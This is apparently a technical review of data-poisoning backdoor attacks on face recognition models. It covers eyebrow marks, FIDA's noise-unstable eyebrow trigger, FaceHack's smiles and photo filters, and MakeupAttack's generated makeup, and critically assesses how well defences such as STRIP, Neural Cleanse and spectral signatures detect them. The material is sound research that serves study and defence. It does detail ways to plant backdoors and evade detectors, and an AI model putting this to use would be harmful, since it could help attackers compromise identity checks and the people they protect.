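Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the window's average brightness in each picture, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances, which measure how much the brightness varies. The covariance σ₁₂ is high when light and dark areas fall in the same places in both pictures. The small constants *c* and *d* keep the formula stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical windows score 1, and the picture's score is the average over all windows. If a mark lowers the score to 0.6 in 3% of the windows and leaves the rest at 1, the picture scores 0.988, or 98.8%.

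The difference hash (dHash) reduces a picture to a short fingerprint. It usually shrinks the picture to 9 × 8 grey pixels and records whether each pixel is brighter than its right-hand neighbour. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 bits, and the similarity of two pictures is the share of bits that match. One differing bit gives 98.44% and two give 96.88%, so the reported 98.19% is probably an average over several photographs, unless the researchers used a longer hash.

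Both measures give high scores to small changes, whatever they look like. When a 224 × 224 pixel picture shrinks to 9 × 8, each new pixel averages about 700 old ones, and an 80-pixel mark almost disappears. A small bright sticker on the nose would also score well, but a guard would notice it immediately. Both measures also compare the altered picture with the original, which a guard does not have. A more direct test would be to have people pick out the altered photographs from a mixed set, but neither abstract mentions one.

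### Whether software would find the mark

A mark that people overlook may still be easy for software to find. Neural Cleanse and other trigger inversion methods search for a small change confined to one area, and a trigger covering 0.16% of the picture fits that description better than sunglasses or a bandana.

Neither abstract reports a test against a defence. The 2020 paper cites no work on defences. The 2021 paper cites Neural Cleanse, STRIP, fine-pruning and activation clustering, but this does not show that the researchers tested them. They could have built on earlier defence experiments with the same kind of network, since *Fine-Pruning* used a backdoored DeepID model in 2018.

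The closest evidence on inversion comes from Raj and colleagues, whose 50 backdoored DeepID models included some with false moustaches as triggers. A version of their method whose first step was equivalent to Neural Cleanse shortlisted the right kind of object for 66% of the models, compared with 74% for the full method. On average, the overlap between the first version's placement of its best candidate and the real trigger was 52% of the total area the two covered. Simple inversion can therefore find the rough position of many worn triggers, at least when the auditor already knows the target identity. Raj and colleagues give no separate figures for moustaches, and none of their triggers was an eyebrow.

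Neural Cleanse missed the small tattoos in Wenger and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the tattoos moved with the face. Marks inside eyebrows also move, but much less if the system first aligns all faces to the same position, so a BHF2 mark on aligned faces looks fairly easy to recover by inversion. BHF2N is harder to judge, because a photo tool may change each face differently.

### FIDA: eyebrow triggers in pre-trained encoders

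Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *FIDA*, used thickened eyebrows as a trigger in a different kind of model, an encoder, which turns a photograph into a feature vector. They tested the attack against several defences. Developers can train an encoder without names or other labels, which is called self-supervised pre-training. In SimCLR, the main method in these experiments, software makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping, recolouring and blurring it. Training then moves the vectors of the two copies closer together and those of different photographs further apart.

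A company can download such an encoder and train a small classifier on top of it with its own labelled pictures. In FIDA, the attacker supplies the encoder after retraining a clean one on a collection of faces, using ten reference photographs to represent the target. The company's data remains clean, so searching it for poisoned images would find nothing.

In the main tests, the classifiers predicted race, emotion or age, and the trigger made them give the label the attacker had chosen. The attack does not make the model name a particular person.

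### The Feature Instability Loss

STRIP and similar defences rely on a trigger's effect staying stable when the photograph is altered. FIDA (Feature Instability-Driven Attack) trains the encoder to remove that stability.

The training minimises the sum of four terms. All of them use cosine similarity *s*, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls to −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the formulas, *f* is the clean encoder and *f′* the backdoored one, *x* is an ordinary face, *T(x)* is the same face with the trigger, and *r* is a reference photograph of the target:

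L₀ = −s(f′(T(x)), f′(r))

L₁ = −s(f′(aug(r)), f(r))

L₂ = −s(f′(x), f(x))

L₃ = s(f′(T(x) + Δ), f′(T(x)))

L₀ moves triggered faces towards the target. L₁ and L₂ keep the vectors of reference photographs and ordinary faces close to those of the clean encoder, where aug(r) is a slightly altered copy of a reference photograph. L₃, the Feature Instability Loss, has no minus sign, so minimising it pushes the vector of a triggered face with random noise Δ away from that of the same face without noise. The trigger then works on an undisturbed photograph, but the photograph's vector shifts when a defender adds noise.

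Chen and colleagues tested FIDA with two face datasets for pre-training and three classification tasks. The success rate was between 97.5% and 99.9% in all six combinations. Clean accuracy stayed within about a point of the clean encoder's with one dataset but fell by 0.6 to 6.0 points with the other, so Chen and colleagues understate the loss when they call it negligible.

### How the defences did

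| Defence | What it does | Result against FIDA |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP and STRIP-CL | Blend the photograph with others and check whether the result changes | Attack success rate unchanged |
| SymND | Adds noise and checks whether the feature vector stays stable | Attack success rate unchanged |
| ASSET | Tries to separate poisoned images by their training loss | Found 0.08% of triggered images |
| DECREE | Inverts the trigger of an encoder | Missed it, with a trigger size of 0.11 against a limit of 0.10 |
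| DeDe | Tries to reconstruct the photograph from its vector | Caught 99.98% of triggered images but rejected 95.7% of clean ones |
| BARBIE | Compares the encoder's weights with those of clean encoders | Flagged FIDA in every test, but also 53% to 57% of clean encoders |
| MIMIC | Trains a new encoder from the suspect one | Success rate cut to between 3% and 46%, with clean accuracy 11 to 14 points lower |

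The attack depends heavily on the instability loss to evade SymND. When Chen and colleagues left that loss out of the race test, the eyebrow trigger had a success rate of 99.7% before any defence, but SymND reduced it to 1.2%. With the loss included, the rate was 99.8% both before and after SymND. The natural look of the eyebrows alone therefore did not protect the attack. SymND may also work against BHF2, whose attacker supplies photographs but does not control the loss, although SymND was built for encoders and might perform differently on a closed-set model. Two of FIDA's authors, Yin and Fang, also co-wrote the SymND paper, so the team knew this defence well.

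The success rates before and after STRIP, STRIP-CL and SymND match to two decimal places in every FIDA test. This is odd, because the paper also reports that clean and triggered photographs get completely overlapping scores, so a filter that rejects a few clean photographs should reject a few triggered ones too. The rates may match because the loss makes triggered photographs less stable than clean ones, while the filters reject only unusually stable photographs. If so, a defender could catch some triggered photographs by also rejecting unusually unstable ones.

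DECREE is the most direct test of inversion on an eyebrow trigger. It divides the size of the smallest trigger it can construct by the largest possible size, and flags an encoder if the ratio is below 0.10. FIDA avoided being flagged by 0.01, and the paper reports only one such measurement. FIDA's trigger darkens both eyebrows entirely, so the smallest BHF2 marks are probably smaller, and DECREE might have flagged them.

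Chen and colleagues argue that DeDe and BARBIE raise too many false alarms to be practical. DeDe does detect the trigger to some extent, catching 31% of triggered photographs when its threshold was set to reject 5% of clean ones. BARBIE's false alarms came from a test that mixed encoders trained on different kinds of data, which its calibration does not allow for. BARBIE might do better if the defender had clean encoders from the same source as the suspect one.

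MIMIC may have worked better than the paper suggests. The highest attack success rates after its repair, 44.5% and 46.3%, come from the race test, where the target label was White. That is the most common label in the test dataset, and the measure appears to count white people whom the model classified correctly. An encoder trained without L₀, the term that links the trigger to the target, still scored 45.3%. MIMIC may therefore have removed nearly all of the backdoor in that test, as it did in the emotion test, where attack success fell below 4%. The loss of clean accuracy would still deter many users.

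### Other triggers and real photographs

FIDA also worked with other changes to the face. In the race test, its success rate was 98.7% for reddened lips, 96.1% for glasses and 81.9% for beards, compared with 99.8% for eyebrows. Chen and colleagues think beards did worse because they cover a larger and more variable part of the face. Other attacks use makeup that adapts to each face.

The researchers drew the triggers on digital photographs instead of using real makeup, beards or glasses, and then simulated poor image quality. Mild blur made little difference, but stronger blur and JPEG compression reduced the success rate substantially. Photographs are usually saved as JPEGs, so this sensitivity to compression could be a serious weakness in practice. Two kinds of random speckle mainly lowered clean accuracy and left the trigger working. This is surprising because the attack trains triggered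 vectors to move when noise appears, but the vectors may move without leaving the region that the classifier assigns to the target.

The experiment closest to face recognition used the encoder to search a gallery of faces for the best match, with about 1% of the 9,131 identities in VGGFace2. With the trigger, the top result belonged to the attacker's target group in 55.8% of searches, compared with 11.7% for a clean encoder on the same photographs. In ordinary searches, the clean encoder ranked the right person first only 50.9% of the time, far too low for an identity check, and the backdoored encoder did so 43.9% of the time. The target was again a group rather than one person, so the test does not show that FIDA would let someone log in as a chosen individual.

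People with naturally thick, dark eyebrows might set off the backdoor by accident. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. In the main race test, the backdoored encoder was slightly more accurate on clean images than the clean encoder, at 76.9% against 76.3%, so accidents were probably rare there. The researchers warn against defences that treat eyebrows, beards or makeup as suspicious in themselves, because such defences would raise more false alarms for some groups of people than for others.

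## Smiles, raised eyebrows and photo filters as triggers

An attacker can smile at a door camera without any preparation, but a mark inside an eyebrow has to be put on a real face first. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) tested whether ordinary facial movements can activate a backdoor, and whether the filters people use to look younger or more cheerful in online photographs can do the same.

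The researchers considered two kinds of system, dating sites and automated passport gates. A dating site might use face recognition to classify its users' profile pictures, and a filtered portrait would look normal among them. At automated passport gates, travellers have to take off hats and glasses but, according to the researchers, typically get no instructions about facial expressions. An operator who knew about the attack could ask for a neutral face, which is much easier for travellers than shaving off a beard.

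### Large, spread out and different on every face

Sarkar and colleagues wanted triggers without the small size, fixed position and constant pattern that the early defences looked for. They picked four of the roughly 50 filters in the photo app FaceApp. The old-age filter adds wrinkles and changes the hair, and the young-age filter smooths lines away. The makeup filter smooths and brightens the face and adds lipstick and other colour. The smile filter redraws the mouth so that the teeth show.

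By their measurements, the smile filter changes 77.7% of an image, the young-age filter 78.7%, the makeup filter 79.9% and the old-age filter 88.4%. The changes also differ from one face to the next. Both properties should make the filters hard for Neural Cleanse to detect, because it searches for one small patch that works on every face. The researchers say that the largest trigger Neural Cleanse detected covered 39% of the image, and they attribute this figure to a model of handwritten digits. Wang and colleagues obtained it on faces, and their limit for digits was 18%, but the filters exceed both figures.

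The variation between faces probably matters more than the trigger's size, because no fixed pattern can put wrinkles in the right place on every face. A large trigger could still be flagged as suspiciously small, since Neural Cleanse measures the total of the mask values. A faint tint over 80% of the picture, with a mask value of 0.1 at each pixel, would count as only 8% of its area.

Natural expressions fit the design argument less well. The researchers tested four: a smile, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes and a slightly open mouth. Like the filters, these vary from face to face, but the researchers acknowledge that each involves only part of the face. They give no measurement of how much of the image an expression changes, so only the filters support their description of all the triggers as large.

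To check that people would not notice the filters, the team compared filtered photographs with the originals using dHash and a similar fingerprint called pHash. The scores were all between 92% and 97%. For comparison, a photograph with purple sunglasses pasted on scored 84% by pHash and 92% by dHash. These scores are all multiples of 1/64, so they probably describe one photograph per filter rather than an average. Sun, Jing and colleagues, who later proposed makeup as a trigger, call the existing triggers for face recognition relatively simple and visible. Visibility may not matter on a dating site, where obviously filtered portraits are not unusual.

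### Filters on ten celebrities

To test the filters, Sarkar and colleagues chose five women and five men at random from VGGFace2, a collection of celebrity photographs, with about 250 to 550 pictures of each. They used so few people because they had to apply the filters by hand. They then trained ResNet-20, a fairly small network, from scratch. The attack was one-to-one, so the filter was meant to make the model mistake one particular celebrity for another.

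The researchers needed a different dataset for the expressions, because they couldn't add natural smiles to existing photographs. They used CelebA, the only one they found that labels both the person and at least four expressions. Because CelebA has at most 35 photographs of each person, they retrained part of Inception V3, a large network already trained on other images, to recognise ten people. The attack was all-to-one, so a smile from any of the ten was meant to make the network identify that person as the target.

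The table gives attack success rates, with clean accuracy in brackets. The lower and higher poisoning settings were 10% and 15% for filters, and 33% and 50% for expressions.

| Trigger | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Old-age filter | 70% (94%) | 85% (90%) |
| Young-age filter | 67% (94%) | 95% (93%) |
| Makeup filter | 58% (93%) | 68% (93%) |
| Smile filter | 82% (91%) | 89% (90%) |
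| Natural smile | 70% (94%) | 90% (94%) |
| Arched eyebrows | 40% (87%) | 70% (86%) |
| Narrowed eyes | 70% (96%) | 60% (94%) |
| Slightly open mouth | 30% (96%) | 80% (96%) |

In Sarkar and colleagues' results, the young-age filter had higher attack success and clean accuracy than the old-age filter at 15%, although they conclude that the latter gave the best combination of the two.

The published poisoning percentages look higher than the share of all training data that was poisoned. In the expression experiment, each person had 20 to 22 clean training photographs, and the attacker added 10 or 20 poisoned ones in total. Ten poisoned photographs among 30 make 33%, and 20 among 40 make 50%, so the published percentages seem to cover only photographs labelled with the target's name. As a share of all the training data, the poisoning rates were about 5% and 9%. If the researchers calculated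 the filter settings in the same way, they correspond to 1–2% of the training data, which makes the attack more practical than it appears from the published percentages.

The researchers don't report accuracy for the same networks trained without a backdoor, so it is unclear how much the backdoors reduce clean accuracy. They required clean accuracy of at least 90%, which the arched-eyebrow models missed at both settings. In the filter experiment, they kept the version of each network that scored best on the test photographs, so those accuracies may be slightly too high.

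### Ten test photographs per expression

Each expression's success rate comes from only ten photographs, one of each person. The natural smile worked on nine of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 99.7%. Narrowed eyes worked on seven, which gives an interval of 35% to 93%. When the researchers added more poisoned images, the success rate for narrowed eyes fell from 70% to 60%, although the paper's text says it rose with the others. The fall means very little because it is a difference of one photograph.

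The ten test photographs, one of each person, also appear to include one of the target. Correctly recognising the target's own smiling face counts as a successful attack, so a model without any backdoor could score 10%. If the model got that photograph right, leaving it out would change the smile's result only slightly, from nine out of ten to eight out of nine. It would matter more for the open mouth at the lower setting, where three successes might become two.

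The filter tests were not much larger. A rate of 81.81% matches 9 out of 11, and 94.73% matches 18 out of 19, so each test probably used between 10 and 20 photographs. The 95% confidence interval for 18 out of 19 runs from 74% to 99.9%. The experiments show that a network can learn a filter or an expression as a trigger, but the tests were too small to rank the eight triggers reliably.

CelebA's labels describe how a face looks in one photograph, where naturally arched eyebrows can look much like raised ones. The arched-eyebrow backdoor may therefore respond partly to a permanent feature, which an attacker without such eyebrows could not produce at will.

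### Other people smile too

Smiles are so common that ordinary users would often trigger the backdoor by accident, which is a problem for the attacker. Sarkar and colleagues describe training the expression models on expressionless photographs of everyone, plus the poisoned photographs with the chosen expression. If the clean test photographs were also expressionless, the 94% accuracy doesn't cover ordinary users who smile at the camera. An all-to-one backdoor would identify most of them as the target. Hats and headbands also triggered the bandana backdoor in Wenger and colleagues' experiments, and smiles are far more common than either.

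An attacker could try to limit these accidents by using a one-to-one backdoor or an expression that people rarely make in front of a camera. The researchers didn't test either option for natural expressions. They also don't report whether the smile backdoor responded to an open mouth, which often accompanies a smile.

They raise the possibility of training a model with the smile filter and then activating the backdoor with a real smile, but leave this to future work. If this worked, the attacker could poison any collection of photographs with an app instead of finding pictures of people smiling. The two triggers had nearly equal success rates at the higher settings, 89% and 90%, but in different networks and different types of attack, so the similarity is weak evidence that one could replace the other. Models trained on pasted sunglasses did respond to real ones, but smiles vary more from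 person to person than pasted sunglasses do.

### How the defences did

Sarkar and colleagues tested six defences against the eight backdoored models and argued, without testing it, that a seventh would fail. The table covers four of the six. NNoculation adds random noise to clean photographs and retrains the model on a mixture of noisy and untouched ones to try to overwrite the backdoor. The researchers used three noise levels, and the last column gives the range of attack success after retraining, with clean accuracy in brackets.

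| Trigger | Neural Cleanse named the target | STRIP caught | Activation clustering caught | Attack success after NNoculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural smile | No | 0% | 0% | 70–90% (90–94%) |
| Arched eyebrows | Yes | 20% | 10% | 10–20% (78–82%) |
| Narrowed eyes | No | 20% | 10% | 20% (92–95%) |
| Slightly open mouth | No | 30% | 60% | 50% (92–94%) |
| Old-age filter | No | 0% | 0% | 0–20% (61–69%) |
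| Young-age filter | No | 0% | 10% | 0–42% (66–76%) |
| Makeup filter | No | 0% | 0% | 37–53% (72–77%) |
| Smile filter | No | 0% | 68% | 16–42% (64–78%) |

Neural Cleanse picked out one label in each of the eight backdoored models, but only the label for arched eyebrows was correct. Random guessing among ten identities would get 0.8 of the eight right on average, so one correct label is no better than chance. The researchers don't report the anomaly indices, which would show whether the chosen labels passed the threshold for a backdoor or merely had the smallest masks. They also didn't run the method on clean models. If it flagged all eight backdoored models and no clean ones, it would have detected every backdoor, despite naming the wrong target in seven of them.

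In five of the eight models, the pattern that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for the true target never produced the target's name when the team pasted it onto clean faces. The search should find a pattern that works on nearly every clean image, whatever the label. A facial trigger could explain a large mask but not a pattern that fails completely, so the search may not have run properly in those five models. In the narrowed-eyes model, the reconstructed pattern worked 50% of the time and the original trigger 60% or 70%, but ten photographs are too few to tell those rates apart.

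STRIP's detection rates of 0% to 30% were measured with a threshold that rejects 1% of clean photographs. The expression tests had only 50 clean photographs, so if the researchers used those to set the threshold, it depended on the one or two clean faces whose predicted names varied least when blended with others. Wenger and colleagues used a looser threshold that rejected 5% of clean photographs, and detected 11% to 41% of worn objects, so facial expressions may be no harder for STRIP to detect than tattoos or tape.

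A weak trigger also helps an attacker evade STRIP, because an open mouth that sometimes fails on an undisturbed photograph will fail more often on a blended one. However, these failures also make the trigger less useful. If the three open-mouth photographs that STRIP caught were among the eight that worked, it stopped 38% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

Sarkar and colleagues found that activation clustering separated 60% of the open-mouth photographs from the target's genuine photographs, 68% of those with the smile filter, and at most 10% for the other triggers. They don't say how many genuine photographs it wrongly grouped with the triggered ones. In Wenger and colleagues' tests, the method flagged more clean photographs than poisoned ones, so even 68% may not be useful to a defender.

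For spectral signatures, the researchers measured how far the network's vectors for each group of photographs extend along the direction in which the vectors vary most. They appear to have found this direction from all the training photographs together rather than separately for each label. Much of the variation in the full set presumably comes from differences between the ten people, so their version may be worse at isolating poison. Even so, the photographs triggered with the makeup filter fell outside the range of the clean ones, and those triggered with an open mouth fell far outside it.

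They also compared the distance between triggered and genuine photographs of the target with the smallest distance between any two real identities. For the open mouth, these distances were 16.7 and 7.1, which clearly separates the triggered photographs from the genuine ones. The young-age filter narrowly exceeded the smallest distance between identities, at 5.8 against 5.6. Plots of the individual photographs showed more overlap, and the researchers judged that only the open mouth stood out. They did not delete the suspicious photographs and retrain the models, so the effect of doing so on attack success is unknown.

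**Input fuzzing**, which two of the three researchers had helped to invent, adds random noise to several copies of an incoming photograph and takes the most common answer. The paper reports the results as a "suppressed attack success rate", but uses the term in two incompatible ways. The caption defines it as the attack success rate that remains after the defence, while the text treats it as the share of triggered photographs that are again identified correctly. The value for the young-age filter is 100%, which means the defence failed completely under the caption's definition but worked every time under the text's.

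The meaning in the text is more plausible, because the researchers chose the noise level that suppressed each attack most and explain that noise undoes the smoothing of the young-age filter. By that definition, the defence corrected 25–100% of filtered photographs and 10–20% of those with an expression. The same noise cut clean accuracy to 41–71% for the filters and 22–26% for the expressions, which is too low for the system to be usable under either definition.

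The NNoculation defence failed for all eight models. The researchers required it to reduce attack success below 10% while keeping clean accuracy within five points of the original. With ten test photographs, this meant that no attack could succeed. If one of the ten was the target's own photograph, even a perfectly repaired model would score 10% and fail, because correctly recognising the target would count as a successful attack.

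By a less strict standard, NNoculation removed much of two backdoors. It cut the success rate of the narrowed-eyes attack from 60% or 70% to 20%, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. At the highest noise level, it also cut the success rate of the arched-eyebrows attack from 40% or 70% to 20%, while clean accuracy fell from 86% or 87% to 82%. The old-age filter stopped working as a trigger at one noise level, but at that level the model recognised only 61% of clean photographs. The natural smile was the most resistant trigger, with a success rate of at least 70% at every noise level.

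### ABS was never run

Like Wenger and colleagues, Sarkar and colleagues could not run ABS on their models, because the released program worked only on CIFAR-10. They argue that it would fail, partly because it was tested on triggers covering no more than 25% of the image. That limit seems to apply only to patches, since Liu and colleagues also designed ABS to detect filters that make a simple change to the whole image. A FaceApp filter makes more complicated changes, but its size alone would not prevent ABS from detecting it.

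The researchers also found that triggered photographs strongly activated several neurons in the layer before the output in all eight models. ABS has trouble detecting backdoors that need several neurons to act together. But one of these neurons might still be enough to change the answer, and testing this would require raising each neuron's value separately. Their remaining argument, that ABS relies on a trigger working on everybody, holds for the filters because those attacks were one-to-one.

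### Filters tested only in one-to-one attacks

That argument about ABS also undermines the other filter results. Sarkar and colleagues say that Neural Cleanse, STRIP and ABS consider only all-to-one attacks, yet they attribute the failures of Neural Cleanse and STRIP to the triggers' size and variability. A plain white square might also evade both defences if it worked on only one person.

Two further tests could have separated the effect of the filters from that of the one-to-one attack. The researchers could have used the same four filters in an all-to-one attack, where evading the defences would have shown that the filters were responsible. If a white square in a one-to-one attack also had a 0% detection rate under STRIP, the filters would have added nothing. The researchers could also have tried the pairwise version of Neural Cleanse, which had worked on ten digits, since ten celebrities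 give the same number of pairs.

It is unclear how far the filter attacks were one-to-one. A network probably needs correctly labelled examples of other people with the same filter to learn that the filter matters only on one person's face. The researchers don't mention including any, or report how their models classified filtered photographs of the other celebrities. If the filter also worked on those people, the attack was partly all-to-one and STRIP's failure would be more significant.

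The results for input fuzzing are consistent with the suspicion that the type of attack made a difference. The researchers describe it as the only defence they tested that takes one-to-one attacks into account, and on the more plausible reading of its results, it corrected more photographs with filter triggers than with expression triggers. But the two experiments also used different networks, photographs and training methods, so this comparison can't show whether the type of attack was responsible.

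The expressions give a fairer test of the claim that facial triggers evade defences, because a smile was meant to work as a trigger on anyone. Of the four, the natural smile evaded the defences best. STRIP and activation clustering caught none of the photographs, Neural Cleanse identified the wrong person, and NNoculation barely weakened its effect. However, catching none of ten photographs is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 31%.

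The paper also doesn't compare these triggers with a simple one in the same models. An appendix shows that handwritten digits with a one-pixel dot are easy to separate from clean images, but there are thousands of near-identical examples of each digit and only about 20 images of each person's face. With so few face images, the defences might also have missed a simple trigger such as a white square.

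Sarkar and colleagues conclude that their triggers circumvent all the proposed defences. They are more careful when discussing individual results, and suggest that an attacker avoid the open mouth and the young-age filter because these are somewhat distinguishable. Their results do support their observation that no single defence detects all the facial triggers. This is a much weaker claim than saying the triggers are undetectable, because a defender can run several defences on one model.

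### The journal version

*FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2022), an extended article in *IEEE Transactions on Biometrics, Behavior, and Identity Science*, reports in its abstract that the attacks also work on real-time face recognition systems. This addresses a gap in the 2020 experiments, which used existing photographs of celebrities even though one intended target was a live passport camera. A live attacker has to produce the right expression on demand and hold it while the system takes the picture.

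The abstract gives no success rate for the real-time attacks. It no longer describes the triggers as large, adaptive and spread over the whole image, but still calls them undetectable. It mentions no correction to the 2020 results.

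## Makeup that varies from face to face

Makeup suits an attacker at an identity check because officials rarely ask people to remove it and it stays in place for the photo. However, FaceHack's makeup filter was the least reliable of the study's four filters. In *MakeupAttack*, Sun, Jing and colleagues (2024) replaced the ready-made filter with a neural network trained both to apply makeup and to help plant the backdoor.

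The researchers give three reasons why attacks that work on pictures of objects often fail on faces. People notice even small changes to a face, so the trigger has to be faint. Photographs of one person vary so much in lighting, pose and expression that a network may overlook a faint trigger. And because different people look so similar, poisoning easily disrupts ordinary recognition.

### Transferring a makeup style

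The generator, the network that applies the makeup, takes a picture of the face to alter and a reference photograph of someone wearing makeup. It returns the first face wearing the second one's makeup. Sun and colleagues based it on PSGAN, an existing design for makeup transfer, and trained it on 2,719 photographs of faces with makeup and 1,115 without.

Two further networks learn to tell generated faces from real ones, and the generator learns to produce pictures that they classify as real. Its training also rewards matching the lip, skin and eye shadow colours to the reference. It penalises unnecessary changes to the face and differences from the original picture after makeup is applied and then removed. The makeup follows each person's features, so the altered pixels differ from one photograph to the next.

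### Sixteen styles to scatter the poison

The attacker prepares 16 reference photographs with different makeup styles. For each face to be poisoned, a program picks the reference that resembles it most overall, as measured by normalised mutual information. Mutual information measures how well the brightness at each point in one picture predicts the brightness at the same point in the other, and normalising puts the scores on a common scale.

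Attackers use several makeup styles to keep the poisoned images from forming a separate group, as defences based on latent separability assume they will. Suppose that 10% of a label's photographs are poisoned and that the trigger shifts their vectors by a distance *d* in the same direction. This adds 0.1 × 0.9 × *d*², or 0.09*d*², to the variance in that direction, which may be enough for spectral signatures to detect. If 16 equally common styles instead shift the vectors in 16 perpendicular directions, each style adds only about 0.006*d*² in its own direction. The ordinary differences between photographs of one person can then hide the shift. Activation clustering has a similar problem because it splits the vectors into two groups, while the poisoned images now form many small ones.

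The idea is older than MakeupAttack. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, found that the latent separability assumption held for a wide range of existing attacks. They broke it by using more varied triggers and a form of poisoning that weakens the link between trigger and target. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) also warns that an attacker who knows about this type of defence can design an attack to evade it.

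Sun and colleagues vary the makeup only in training, where the 16 styles may hide the poisoned photographs. To activate the backdoor, they apply only the style that the program chose most often, because a single style works more reliably.

### Training the generator against the model

Relabelling made-up faces teaches the model to give them the target's name, but their vectors may still lie some way from those of the target's genuine photographs. Sun and colleagues reduce this gap by adjusting the makeup. They continue training the generator with an extra term, the perceptual loss, whose main part is the average of

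1 − cos(M(g), M(G(s, r) + ψ))

Here *G(s, r)* is the face *s* wearing the makeup from reference *r*, *g* is a genuine photograph of the target, and *ψ* is random noise. *M* is the part of the face recognition model that turns a photograph into a feature vector. The loss falls as the made-up face moves closer to the target in feature space. Training with noise helps the generator produce makeup that still works when the picture is slightly altered. FIDA, the eyebrow attack on encoders, instead trained its trigger to become unstable under noise.

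Sun and colleagues describe the generator and the model as guiding each other repeatedly, but their experiments included only one such exchange. They trained the model on the poisoned data for 150 epochs (passes through the data), fine-tuned the generator against the half-trained model, remade the poisoned photographs and trained the model for another 150 epochs.

### Is it a black-box attack?

Sun and colleagues call MakeupAttack a black-box attack, meaning the attacker can query the model and poison some training data but can't look inside the model. The perceptual loss doesn't fit this description because it uses feature vectors from inside the target model, and training the generator with it normally requires gradients, which show how those vectors change with each pixel. The attacker also has to obtain the half-trained model and replace the poisoned photographs before training resumes.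 A dishonest training firm could do all this, but not someone who only contributes pictures to a dataset.

An attacker could perhaps fine-tune the generator against their own substitute model, but the paper doesn't test this. It does test a version that skips the fine-tuning and leaves the poisoned photographs unchanged throughout. This version needs only poisoned data, and its average success rates on the two datasets were 95.4% and 99.7%, less than a percentage point below those of the full attack.

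Fine-tuning mattered more for clean accuracy. On PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures, it raised the average from 85.1% to 89.4%. The paper's text gives the largest gain as 1.85 points, but its results show gains of about 5.5 points for two of the three networks. Without fine-tuning, the backdoored model was about four points less accurate than a clean one, a gap that a careful customer might notice.

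### Success rates and small face datasets

Sun and colleagues used closed-set models with the Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 architectures. They selected 62 people with 72 photographs each from PubFig, and 270 people with 500 each from VGGFace2. The poisoning rate was always 10%. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the three networks, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Attack | PubFig | VGGFace2 |
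|---|---|---|
| None | – (89.0%) | – (98.7%) |
| BadNets (white square) | 100% (87.0%) | 99.6% (98.3%) |
| Blend (faint noise over the whole picture) | 100% (87.5%) | 100% (98.4%) |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 23.6% (80.7%) | 99.9% (98.3%) |
| ISSBA (hidden pattern, different in each picture) | 58.1% (69.2%) | 100% (76.9%) |
| Refool (faint reflection, labels unchanged) | 25.0% (85.4%) | 68.1% (98.3%) |
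| SIG (wave pattern, labels unchanged) | 11.1% (85.8%) | 49.0% (98.3%) |
| MakeupAttack without fine-tuning | 95.4% (85.1%) | 99.7% (98.1%) |
| MakeupAttack | 96.0% (89.4%) | 99.8% (98.4%) |

MakeupAttack's clean accuracy was never more than about 0.8 points below that of the same network without a backdoor. On PubFig its average was 0.4 points higher, but this means little because the difference probably amounts to fewer than two photographs. Nearly all the PubFig percentages match whole numbers out of 434, so the test set probably had 434 photographs, seven of each person.

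WaNet, which warps the picture too slightly for people to notice, almost always worked on VGGFace2 and mostly failed on PubFig. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attacker had at most 446 poisoned photographs from PubFig but up to 13,500 from VGGFace2. A few hundred examples are enough for a network to learn a white square, which looks the same every time, but it probably needs many more to pick out a slight warp among the differences in pose and expression between photographs of one person. WaNet also lowered the PubFig models' clean accuracy by eight points, and they may have memorised some of the mislabelled faces instead of learning the warp.

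An attack that fails on a small face dataset may therefore succeed on a larger one at the same poisoning rate. This matters for the experiments with sunglasses and smiles, most of which involved only ten people. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of data, but the two datasets also differ in the number of people and probably in picture quality. Repeating the VGGFace2 experiment with only 446 poisoned photographs would show how much the number of poisoned photographs matters.

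### Did the scattering defeat the defences?

Sun and colleagues report that spectral signatures gave poisoned and clean photographs outlier scores that overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them. But the method is designed for cases where poison is a minority of a label's photographs, and here it was the large majority. On PubFig, with 62 people, poisoning 10% of all the photographs gave the target's label to about 6.2 people's worth of them, so poison made up about 87% of the target's photographs. On VGGFace2 it made up about 97%.

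Each person started with the same number of photographs, but after poisoning the target had about eight times as many as anyone else in PubFig and about 31 times as many in VGGFace2. Counting the photographs under each name would have exposed the attack without any analysis of feature vectors. A real attacker would need a much lower poisoning rate, and the paper doesn't report whether makeup still works at such a rate.

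Sun and colleagues plotted VGGFace2 feature vectors compressed to two dimensions, and the poisoned photographs were more widely scattered with 16 makeup styles than with one. The compression method, t-SNE, can distort distances between groups, so the plot is weak evidence of scattering. They didn't test the defences against a single-style version of the attack, which would have shown whether the variety of styles helped the attack evade them.

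The researchers compared three ways of choosing the makeup style, but measured only attack success and clean accuracy. On PubFig, choosing by mutual information gave 97.3% attack success and 85.2% clean accuracy, while random choice gave 96.3% and 82.7%. Choosing by structural similarity, which the eyebrow researchers used to compare pictures, gave 92.6% and 81.6%. On VGGFace2, the three methods were within half a point of each other.

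STRIP also failed to separate triggered photographs from clean ones when Sun and colleagues blended each with 100 others. They trained the makeup to withstand noise, which should make it easier for STRIP to detect, but blending in a second face probably obscures makeup much more than noise does. They describe no STRIP test on the same models with a white square as the trigger, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from the makeup rather than from STRIP's difficulty with faces.

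### SentiNet: cutting out the suspicious region

MakeupAttack was also tested against *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018), a defence that checks incoming photographs for a small region that controls the model's output. SentiNet was designed for triggers that occupy one compact area and work on many different pictures.

SentiNet first uses Grad-CAM to make a heat map of the parts of the suspicious photograph that most support the network's label. Some of these parts may be ordinary features, so SentiNet also makes heat maps for other likely labels and subtracts the areas they share. It then pastes the remaining region onto clean test images. If the network gives most of them the suspicious photograph's label, the region may contain a trigger.

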